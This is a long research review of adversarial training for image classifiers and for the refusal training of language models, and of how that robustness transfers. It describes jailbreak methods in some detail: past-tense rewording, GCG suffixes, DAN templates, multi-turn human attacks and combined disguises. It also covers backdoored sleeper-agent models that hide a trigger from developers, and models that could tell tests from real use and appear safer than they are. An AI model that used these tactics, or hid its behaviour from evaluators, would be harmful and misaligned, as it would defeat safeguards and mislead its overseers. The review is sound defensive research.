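A limit on each pixel is only one way to define a small change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on five kinds of perturbation and tested every network on all five, using 32 combinations of kind and size. Three kinds limited the change to each pixel ($L_\infty$), the sum of all the changes ($L_1$), or the square root of the sum of their squares ($L_2$). The fourth limited changes to the picture's JPEG-compressed form, and the fifth warped the picture as if it were printed on rubber.

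Training on strong warping made networks more resistant to strong warping but less resistant to every other kind of attack, which is clear negative transfer. Networks trained on $L_2$ perturbations were slightly less resistant to $L_\infty$ attacks than $L_\infty$-trained networks, but more resistant to all other kinds. Kang and colleagues warn that testing at one perturbation size can hide such effects, because every defence appears to transfer when the attack is too weak.

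Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some trade-offs are unavoidable, at least in a simple artificial task. A classifier must predict a label $y$, either $+1$ or $-1$, from one strong clue and many weak ones. The strong clue usually equals $y$. Each weak clue is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

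An attacker with a small $L_\infty$ budget can shift every weak clue by $2\eta$, which makes them look exactly like weak clues for the opposite label. An attacker with an $L_1$ budget of 2 can reverse the strong clue and leave the weak ones alone. An input whose strong clue points to $+1$ and whose weak clues point to $-1$ could then be a $+1$ example after the $L_\infty$ attack or a $-1$ example after the $L_1$ attack. The two cases are statistically identical, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong in one of them. Its error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least one half, no better than guessing.

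Real pictures contain more clues than this, so the proof doesn't show that every defence must involve the same trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on the small colour photographs, and their results give very different transfer ratios. The accuracies marked "about" are calculated from averages they report.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy without adversarial training | Accuracy after training | Transfer ratio |
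|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ noise | $L_\infty$ noise | 0% | 53.4% | 0.81 |
| $L_\infty$ noise | $L_1$ noise | 0% | about 19% | 0.26 |
| $L_\infty$ noise | Small rotations and shifts | 5.9% | about 9% | 0.05 |
| Small rotations and shifts | $L_\infty$ noise | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Barnett and Ceci's objection to a single effect size applies to these four ratios. The first two rows are also hard to explain by similarity alone. The similarity between $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ noise is the same in both directions, yet training on one transferred about three times as well as training on the other.

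Training on several kinds of perturbation together improved robustness. A network trained on both $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ noise kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could pick the worse of the two for each picture, compared with 16.4% for a network trained only on $L_\infty$ noise. A network with no trade-off could have reached 66.2%. But blending the trained kinds made attacks more effective. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation with weaker noise against a network trained on both $L_\infty$ noise and rotations, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On the handwritten digits, the same method reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. The mixtures of simple techniques that got past Claude v1.3 are a rough parallel in language.

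Even optimising the attack during training can fail to make a model robust. When Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit classifier on three kinds of noise at once, it again learned to make its gradients useless for finding attacks of two of those kinds. It seemed robust until they tried attacks that don't use gradients, which cut its accuracy to about half.

### A filter for violent stories

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, applied adversarial training to text instead of images. They set the much stricter goal of building a system that would never fail in a certain way. They used injuries in fiction as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a separate classifier had to reject that sentence if a character was newly injured in it.

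The attackers were mostly paid contractors, who looked for descriptions of injuries that the classifier would label safe. They began by writing examples unaided. The researchers then had GPT-3 paraphrase those examples and kept the paraphrases that the classifier still labeled safe. Finally, they gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score. Clicking on a word showed plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. The final total was 166,210 examples, of which almost 19,000 were adversarial.

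Ziegler and colleagues judged the defence partly by how long a contractor needed to find a failure:

| Average time to find one failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, while the tool cut it by more than a third, so a contractor using the tool against the trained classifier was only slightly slower than one working without it against the original. The final classifier had trained on both unaided and tool-assisted examples, so neither column measures transfer to a new style. Earlier rounds showed some sign of transfer, since classifiers trained only on unaided examples and paraphrases already took longer to beat with the tool.

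The contractors' habits limited this. Their later examples tended to be borderline, such as a passage implying that a character had died earlier. When members of the research team used the same tool with different tactics, they found failures involving direct, explicit injuries. Evidently, the same tool can produce attacks that are new to a classifier when different people use it.

On ordinary story continuations, the training made no measurable difference. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a random test set. Both missed so few because they used a very cautious threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This did little harm here because the story generator could propose another sentence, but a chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

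Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team's original announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its aim. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier assigned it a 0.10% probability of injury.

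dmz also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning the telltale signs of text produced by these particular attacks. That would be Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements at work, with the contractors' style as the shared element. Another follow-up result complicates this reading. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier still judged more than 99% of a held-back set of tool-assisted examples to be safe. As with the phishing drills, it is hard to tell a lesson that failed to transfer from one that the trainee barely learned, and the classifier was small even for 2022.

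The team thought that better execution might have helped. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could reuse a tactic that worked. Retraining after every small batch would have forced the contractors to find new tactics, much as Mądry and colleagues' method recomputes its perturbations. The team also regretted asking contractors for the lowest possible score instead of the worst possible injury. They thought the project gave little evidence about whether a more careful attempt would succeed.

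### A planted trigger

The violence filter's remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones, because attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a weakness to test whether safety training would remove it. The researchers, mainly at Anthropic, trained language models to behave helpfully in general but do something undesirable when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. In one version, the trigger made the model produce a hostile sentence.

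They then acted as a developer who knows about the hostile sentence but not the trigger. Another language model wrote red-team prompts intended to provoke the sentence, and some succeeded without containing the trigger. The researchers penalised the model for its bad answers. After this training, the model almost never produced the hostile sentence in response to the red-team prompts, but it still did so when the trigger appeared.

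This can happen because, before the adversarial training, the model also misbehaved on prompts that merely resembled its trigger, and the training penalised only those mistakes. The model could avoid every penalty either by dropping the behaviour altogether or by confining it to the exact trigger. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger better and so hide the problem from the developer. Held-out prompts from the same red-team model would not have exposed the problem either, because they would also have lacked the trigger.

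The training worked almost perfectly on the attacks it covered and almost not at all on the planted trigger, which is about as badly as transfer can fail. The experiment is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately tied the behaviour to the trigger. An ordinary jailbreak exploits a gap that nobody planted, and the model may have no comparably sharp rule separating it from the training prompts.

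In July 2026, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), went a step further and built models in which training in one context damages behaviour in another. Their idea is that a model may contain several patterns of behaviour, or policies, and that training can change which one it expresses without changing the policies themselves. If policy $\pi_i$ has weight $w_i$, the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

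$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Reinforcement learning raises the weight of the policies that earn the highest reward on the training prompts. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version where only the weights can change, the weight of every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually shrinks to zero. How a policy behaves on other prompts doesn't affect its weight.

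In a demonstration, the researchers gave a small open model multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. They first trained it to mix two policies, one that answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and one that did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone then raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B from 40% to zero. Training on B had the opposite effect. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. The researchers saw the same pattern in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

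A further experiment resembles the way developers patch a defence after each new attack. The researchers marked each question with a year, then trained the model on questions marked 2025 and afterwards on those marked 2026. Each round fixed the model's answers for the year it covered. Accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero throughout, because every policy in the mixture refused them.

Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as proof that such failures are possible and don't claim that they closely resemble natural ones. The contexts had explicit labels, and the researchers supplied the policies in advance. A deployed model would have to learn to distinguish the contexts by itself. This is more plausible now than when Hubinger and colleagues planted their trigger, since Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real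 use. If a model can recognise red-team prompts as tests, it could in principle learn to refuse them without becoming any safer with real users. The developer wouldn't detect this kind of negative transfer, because its own results would show only improvement.

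## Refusal training met by a change of tense and by long conversations

In 2024, two studies looked for weaknesses that nobody had planted in chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. One changed the tense of the requests, and the other gave experienced attackers half an hour to persuade a model to comply through conversation.

### Asking about the past

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, hacking and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reworded each request 20 times as a question about how people did such things in the past. The attack succeeded on a request if any of the 20 rewordings drew a harmful answer. GPT-4, the open model Llama 3 70B and a simple set of rules each scored the answers separately. The researchers then repeated the experiment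 in the future tense.

The table gives the share of the 100 requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Direct request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
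| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

Repeated tries explain only part of this. A single past-tense rewording already succeeded on 57% of requests against GPT-4o.

The judges' scores differ a good deal, by 42 percentage points for R2D2. One reason may be that an answer about history can be on topic without being much help to someone who wants to do the thing today. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many answers from o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, were less specific than a real attacker would want. Even by the stricter Llama judge, though, the change of tense raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 1% to 65%.

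The attack worked on nearly every request about hacking, fraud or economic harm, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the latter requests contain more conspicuous words, which often trigger a refusal by themselves, in any tense. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict this, since the training prompts and the attacks share that vocabulary.

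The researchers' main explanation for why tense matters is that the refusal examples contained few past-tense requests, a case of mismatched generalization. By contrast, they note that other studies had found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages, perhaps because a model represents a sentence and its translation similarly, whereas it has to represent different tenses differently. People see translating a request as a far bigger change than altering its tense, so if this explanation is right, human judgements of near and far transfer are a poor guide to what will be new to a model. But the researchers did not examine the models' representations, and another explanation is that models have learned, correctly, that most questions about history are harmless. The weaker results for the future tense are consistent with both explanations.

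### R2D2 and the suffix attack

R2D2 did worst, although it was the only model in the experiment known to have had adversarial training against an optimised attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, which was built to resist greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). This attack adds tokens to the end of a harmful request and uses the model's gradients to keep changing them, making a compliant answer more likely. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish.

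Adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues requires fresh attacks at every step, and GCG needed about 20 minutes to produce one. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each step they drew eight from the pool, improved them against the current model with five rounds of GCG, and trained the model on the results. Every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied. For an attack prompt $x$, a harmful target text $t$ and a fixed refusal $r$, training minimised

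$$-\log\bigl(1-\pi(t\mid x)\bigr)\;-\;\log \pi(r\mid x)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}.$$

The first term makes the harmful text less probable, and the second makes the refusal more probable. The third, the usual loss on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

This worked well against GCG, which succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a model of the same size with conventional safety training. R2D2 also resisted every other attack in the test better than Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without the adversarial training. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent English. Mazeika and colleagues warned at the time that training on a few attacks and hoping the defense would generalize might not be enough.

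The past-tense result supports them. Nobody ran the past-tense attack on Zephyr, the untrained model, so the exact transfer ratio is unknown, but it has an upper limit because Zephyr's failure rate can't exceed 100%. By the GPT-4 judge, R2D2 failed on 98% of past-tense requests, so its training lowered the rate by at most 2 percentage points and the transfer ratio must be close to zero. By the Llama judge, R2D2 failed on 56%, so training could have lowered the rate by up to 44 points. The past-tense attack also had 20 tries at each request.

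R2D2 is a poor proxy for a commercial model, however. Apart from the pool of attacks, its training data consisted of ordinary conversations, and it gave harmful answers to 23% of the requests even when the researchers asked directly. It may have learned to refuse requests with gibberish attached without learning much about harmful requests in general. The future-tense results support this explanation. Two of the three judges rated the future tense more effective than the past against R2D2, so the model was probably vulnerable to fluent rewording of any sort.

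### A cheap repair

Andriushchenko and Flammarion next tried to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. They took 50 of the 100 harmful requests, generated 394 past-tense rewordings, and paired each with a one-line refusal. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs mixed with ordinary conversations, then attacked it with past-tense versions of the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

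| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mix contained 394 refusals. Only the amount of ordinary conversation changed, from roughly 19,000 examples in the 2% mix to 7,500 in the 5% mix and about 900 in the 30% mix. The 2% mix looks like the best trade-off, since it removed two thirds of the successful attacks and added three percentage points of over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more data to improve the trade-off further.

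Wei and colleagues did not expect more data to fix failures caused by competing objectives, so a gap that closed after only 394 examples more likely came from missing coverage in the training data. That so few were needed also shows that the model could already recognise the harmful content of a past-tense question and needed only a little training to refuse it.

This result is much weaker evidence that the repaired model was safer in general. The test requests were new, but the same model had reworded them in the same way as the training requests, which makes this the easiest of the tests of novelty. The researchers did not try the future tense, or any other style of attack, on the repaired model. The model might have learned that a dangerous request stays dangerous in any tense, or merely that it should refuse questions about the past on certain topics. The rise in over-refusal suggests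 something closer to the second. The measured rise may understate the problem, because the harmless requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense. Harmless questions about the past, such as a history student's, might have been refused more often than the 6% or 22% in the table.

A developer can also make such a repair only after learning of the attack. In the experiment, GCG suffixes that other researchers had computed on an older open model succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% against the newer GPT-4o, as scored by the Llama judge. The past-tense attack, scored by the same judge, succeeded on 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. OpenAI had evidently dealt with the known attack between the two models, while the unknown one became more effective. The two models differ in many other ways, and some of the rise may be because GPT-4o is better able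 to give a detailed answer.

### The past tense on later models

The attack was public, and developers could easily counter it by adding past-tense refusals to their training, but a year later models still varied in how well they resisted it. In an exchange of safety tests with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) put 60 prohibited questions to models from both companies, each in about 20 disguises. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the disguises, including older role-play attacks, but the past tense succeeded against them most often. OpenAI's o3 resisted it better, while it still worked frequently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

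OpenAI compared the disguises only in words and gave no separate rate for the past tense. It also found that its automatic judge made many errors, especially when scoring the Claude models. It is unclear why o3 did better. It reasons before answering, but so did the two Claude models. OpenAI may also have trained o3 on past-tense examples. In tests on image generators, *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) again found past-tense rewording effective and future-tense rewording less so.

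In a larger test, familiar disguises rarely worked against recent Claude models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attempt as a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. Six fixed disguises, including encodings, ciphers and role play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. Even if every success was on a different request, the disguises worked for at most about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% to Fable 5.

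Fresh wording succeeded more often. In one attack, another language model rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing how the target responded. This succeeded on 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against the newer Fable 5.1. An attack that explored many rewordings and kept the promising ones succeeded on 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8% of requests against the same three models. These rates are far below those of 2024, so the newer models' defenses extend beyond the specific disguises they were patched against. But Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 did not carry over to Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could explain part of that reversal.

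### Half an hour with a human attacker

Most of these attacks consist of one message, and much refusal training uses short conversations with a single request. Real users can reply to a refusal, or change the subject and come back to it later. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether the protection lasts through a longer conversation.

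They hired experienced red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. Each had up to 30 minutes to obtain a given harmful answer through an ordinary chat interface. If the first person got only part of the answer, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. A human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to accept the final result. The targets were 240 harmful requests and four defended versions of Llama 3 8B:

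- RR, or representation rerouting, which disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content.
- LAT, or latent adversarial training, which trains the model against disturbances to its internal activations.
- DERTA, which trains the model to break off and refuse partway through a harmful answer.
- CYGNET, a closed commercial model that uses a relative of RR.

The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message. The table shows the share of the 240 requests on which attackers succeeded.

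| Defence | Human attackers | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' own tests) | 0% (developers' own tests) |

Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and about 92% needed more than one message. Li and colleagues released 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts in total, after removing sensitive ones.

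The automated tests also ranked the defences incorrectly. CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but was weaker against human attackers, although the developers' tests of CYGNET may have used a different set-up.

The red teamers' comments help explain their success. In half an hour, a person could look for each defence's weaknesses. Several noticed that RR produced nonsense whenever certain words came up, so they agreed on substitute words with the model before asking their question. The same sensitivity ruined innocent conversations about medicine. Asking the model to reverse the meaning of its answers worked well on DERTA and CYGNET but hardly at all on LAT, where one attacker found that a change of tone worked instead.

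The comparison is uneven, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The human red teamers had many messages, feedback from the model and sometimes a second or third attacker, while the automated attacks had one message each. But two of the automated attacks had access to the model's parameters, which the people lacked. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of human ingenuity. It also gives no transfer ratio, because the red teamers did not attack Llama 3 8B without a defence. One red teamer thought LAT was only slightly harder to break than the ordinary model, while others found it among the hardest they had encountered. Li and colleagues left out R2D2 and other defences trained against one particular attack.

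### Is it the length of the conversation?

Longer training examples should help if refusal training fails in long conversations because it consisted of short ones, but they might do little if people found better wording as they went along. Crescendo, a well-known attack that leads a model gradually from innocent questions to a harmful one, sometimes ends with a question in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this last question often works without the conversation before it, which is a reason to suspect that the wording is responsible.

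Tests on newer models support both explanations to some extent. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the networking company Cisco, which sells AI security products, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with longer ones on 15 closed models. With longer attacks, the success rate per attack rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. It fell from 63.6% to 28.9% for Amazon's Nova Lite, and also fell for two other Nova models. The two kinds of attack came from separate collections, so they may differ in harmful goals and writing quality as well as length. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that companies often put around them.

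*MultiBreak* (2026) used the same harmful goals for single messages and for conversations, and the conversations succeeded more often, though different methods produced the two sets of prompts. In a small test of three models from early 2026, *ADVERSA* (2026) reported success in 4 of 15 conversations, but three of the four succeeded with the first message. Two of those three presented the request as academic research. In *Automating Deception* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini were less likely to produce offensive content after earlier conversation than when asked directly, perhaps because the conversation gave them more evidence of what the user wanted.

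The rates also depend heavily on the experimenters' choices. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave five multi-turn attacks the same number of turns and retries, and some lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also altered the results. They traced most of the remaining variation to how well each attack's prompts were written, and less to how the prompts were revised or the conversation was steered. Long conversations do seem to expose gaps in many current models, but a good part of their effect probably comes from better wording and more tries.

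### Combining familiar techniques

An attacker can also combine several known techniques in one message. In April 2026, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The attack combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role for the model to play, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. The researchers wrote 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm. The reported success rate rose from 14.3% for the table alone to 71.4% for all three together.

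Those percentages represent one category out of seven and five out of seven, so the 70 prompts provide less precision than the decimals suggest. If adding elements made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about one time in ten. The table and the confidence rating together also succeeded in five categories, so there is no sign that the expert role added anything. The researchers say the model resists each of the three elements individually, but they tested only the table by itself.

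Their explanation is that the extra tasks use up the model's capacity to reason about safety. They did not measure this, and the results also fit a simpler account, that the model had seen few training examples with this combination of features. Training on combined attacks should help if the simpler account is right, but might not if theirs is. The finding itself is better supported, because it agrees with Wei and colleagues' results on Claude v1.3 and with OpenAI's exchange of tests in 2025. In those tests, o3 resisted most distracting instructions and most encodings, but still gave harmful answers to some prompts that combined an encoding with several sets of distracting instructions.

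## Training on tactics collected from real users: WildJailbreak

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected tactics from real conversations and combined them in many ways to make new red-team prompts. They used this method, WildTeaming, to build WildJailbreak, a public dataset of 262,000 training examples, and then trained the same model on different parts of it. Their results are detailed enough to calculate transfer ratios in several directions.

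### From chat logs to training examples

Jiang and colleagues took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged from two public collections of chats between people and chatbots. They kept about 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, and listed 35 tactics after reading some 200 of them. They then used GPT-4 to separate the underlying request in each prompt from its disguise and to label each tactic, either as one on the list or as a new one. This gave about six tactics per prompt. Grouping tactics with similar definitions produced 5,688 clusters, including putting a disclaimer before the harmful part and hiding it in humour.

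For the dataset, GPT-4 wrote plain harmful requests and GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each. GPT-4 or Mixtral, an open model, then disguised the requests with two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and filters discarded versions that were off topic or no longer harmful. Each disguised request was paired with the refusal written for its plain version. Harmless requests went through much the same process but were paired with helpful answers. Many of the plain harmless requests sound dangerous, such as a question about exterminating pests at home.

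| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless | 50,050 | 78,706 |

The disguises used only the 500 most common clusters of tactics, so more than 5,000 rarer ones played no part in the training.

### Transfer in both directions

The control, which had no safety training, was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on about 300,000 general instructions from which the researchers had removed refusals. Some of the original answers began with a refusal and then complied. For the main experiment, the researchers added 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 of each kind. They trained other versions on only some of the kinds.

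Three tests measured attack success, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. The first used 159 plain requests from HarmBench. The second, WildJailbreak's own held-out test, used 2,000 disguised requests. The third used 300 prompts that combined harmful requests with DAN ("Do Anything Now") templates, which are jailbreaks that people wrote and other researchers had collected separately. All three tests took their harmful requests from HarmBench and used the same judge, so they differ mainly in the disguise.

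| Examples added | Success, plain requests | Success, WildJailbreak test | Success, DAN set | Harmless disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Plain and disguised, harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
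| Disguised, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

For the model trained on all four kinds, the WildJailbreak test gives the fall on trained attacks and the DAN set gives the fall on new ones:

$$T = \frac{(66.0-14.0)/66.0}{(71.0-1.7)/71.0} = \frac{0.788}{0.976} \approx 0.81.$$

About four fifths of the protection carried over to the human-written templates, with little effect on the model's general abilities.

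Training on plain requests alone transferred poorly to disguised ones. It cut the attack success rate by 96.8% on plain harmful requests (from 59.1% to 1.9%), but by only 19.0% on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests (from 71.0% to 57.5%). The transfer ratio is 0.190/0.968, or about 0.20.

Adding more plain examples helped little. In further runs with half as much general data, increasing the plain examples from 2,000 to 60,000 lowered the success rate of disguised requests only from 64.0% to 57.0%. As with the past tense, a small number of examples of the right kind had a large effect. Training on 2,000 examples spread over all four kinds lowered the rate to 9.5%, from 72.5% with no safety examples.

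How well safety training on plain harmful prompts protects a model also depends on how the harmful request is disguised. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), this training made a reasoning model substantially more resistant to the past-tense attack and to attacks that write the start of the model's answer for it, but it gave less protection on WildJailbreak.

Transfer in the reverse direction was better. Training on disguised requests alone lowered attack success on plain ones from 59.1% to 20.8%, a ratio of about 0.67. One plausible reason is that a disguised request still contains the plain one, so a model that learns to find it has learned most of what it needs to handle direct requests. The theory of identical elements doesn't explain the asymmetry by itself, because the two kinds of request share the same features whichever one the model trains on. It is also surprising that the model still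 answered about a fifth of the plain harmful requests after training on 50,000 disguised ones.

The asymmetry between WildJailbreak and DAN was greater still. Training on DAN prompts lowered attack success on the DAN set from 66.0% to 27.3%, but on the WildJailbreak test only from 71.0% to 68.3%. The proportional reduction on WildJailbreak was about 0.06 times that on DAN. The theory of varied practice predicts that training on a broad collection of tactics protects against a narrow one better than the reverse. But WildJailbreak is also much larger, and the DAN training was less effective even on its own kind of attack.

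Comparing datasets of equal size removes one of these complications. With 60,000 examples each, training on the full mixture and training on the disguised examples alone worked about equally well on the WildJailbreak test, at 2.3% and 2.8%. The mixture did far better on plain requests, at 2.5% against 15.7%. It did slightly worse on the DAN set, at 14.3% against 10.7%, but with 300 prompts that gap could be chance. Adding plain requests therefore seems to have improved the model's handling of plain requests but not its protection against new disguises. The disguised examples already covered hundreds of tactics, so this isn't a clean test of varied practice. A better test would change the number of tactics while keeping the number of examples fixed.

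### Why the harmless examples matter

Models trained only on harmful requests, including disguised ones, refused more than half of 250 harmless disguised requests, compared with 0.8% for the control. This over-refusal is clear negative transfer, and it was specific to disguised requests. On plain harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model trained on both plain and disguised harmful requests refused 10.0%, compared with 8.4% for the control.

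Less predictably, harmless examples also improved protection against new attacks. Among models trained only on disguised requests, adding harmless ones to the harmful ones lowered the attack success rate on the DAN set from 44.3% to 16.0% and raised the transfer ratio from 0.33 to 0.79. The success rate of plain harmful requests also fell, from 32.1% to 20.8%.

A model that has seen only harmful requests in this style can do well in training by refusing everything in the style. That rule is useless against plain requests and unreliable against DAN templates. It fails in training once harmless requests appear in the same style, so the model has to consider the request itself. This explanation is an inference, because Jiang and colleagues didn't test which features their models relied on. The benefit may not be general, since *Self-Mined Hardness* found that adding harmless lookalikes made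 a set of public jailbreaks slightly more successful.

Models trained only on harmful examples did better on WildJailbreak's own attack test. Attacks succeeded against them 0.2% and 1.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% and 2.5% for the corresponding models also trained on harmless examples. A developer who chose by that test alone would have picked the models with worse protection against DAN. Schmidt and Bjork warned trainers of human skills about the same mistake.

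### What the two attack tests leave out

WildJailbreak's held-out test contains new requests but no new tactics. The researchers generated its prompts with the same method and the same 500 clusters of tactics as the training data. They replaced some stock openings with synonyms but acknowledge that their prompts may carry the style of the models that wrote them. A test drawn from the thousands of rarer clusters would have been harder.

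The DAN templates differ more, because people wrote them, but many of their tactics may be familiar. The researchers found 510 clusters of tactics in 666 DAN prompts, at about the same density as in the chat logs. They didn't report how many of these clusters also appeared in the training data, and chatbot users may have pasted DAN templates into the conversations that WildTeaming mined. The ratio of 0.81 is therefore evidence of transfer to new authors and new wording, but much weaker evidence of transfer to unknown tactics.

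Both sets are also static, so they don't measure how much an attacker can gain from repeated attempts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the prompts in WildJailbreak's test. When WildTeaming could keep trying new combinations against the same model, it succeeded on 79.9% of HarmBench requests, after about nine attempts on average. Even WildTeaming is not very adaptive, because it combines requests and tactics at random and doesn't learn from its successes, as *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out. Jiang and colleagues don't report running this kind of repeated search against the models they trained on WildJailbreak.

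### Results against newer attacks

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models, notes WildJailbreak's popularity as safety training data and uses its held-out prompts as a test. ReSA, a dataset covered in a later section, also builds on WildJailbreak.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models the Tülu 3 safety training, which includes WildJailbreak. They tested the models on 3,212 disguised harmful prompts from public collections, after removing prompts that overlapped with the training data. On average, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time according to an automatic judge, or 27.8% after correcting for the judge's errors. Both figures are far above the 1.7% that Jiang and colleagues measured. However, the models had only 1 billion parameters, and counting every failure to refuse is a looser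 standard than counting only harmful answers.

The experiment mainly tested whether models trained in the same way fail to refuse the same prompts. Chang and colleagues compared models whose initial training on text used the same data but different random seeds. For each pair, they correlated how often the two models failed to refuse each prompt. The correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.98 for models that shared the initial training and differed only in the order of their later training examples. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates against one model was also the most effective against the other in only 27% of pairs with different initial training, compared with 67% of pairs that shared it. Two models can learn different things from the same examples, so the features that attacks share with training prompts cannot fully predict which attacks will work. The ratios for WildJailbreak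 come from one base model and may partly reflect its particular training run.

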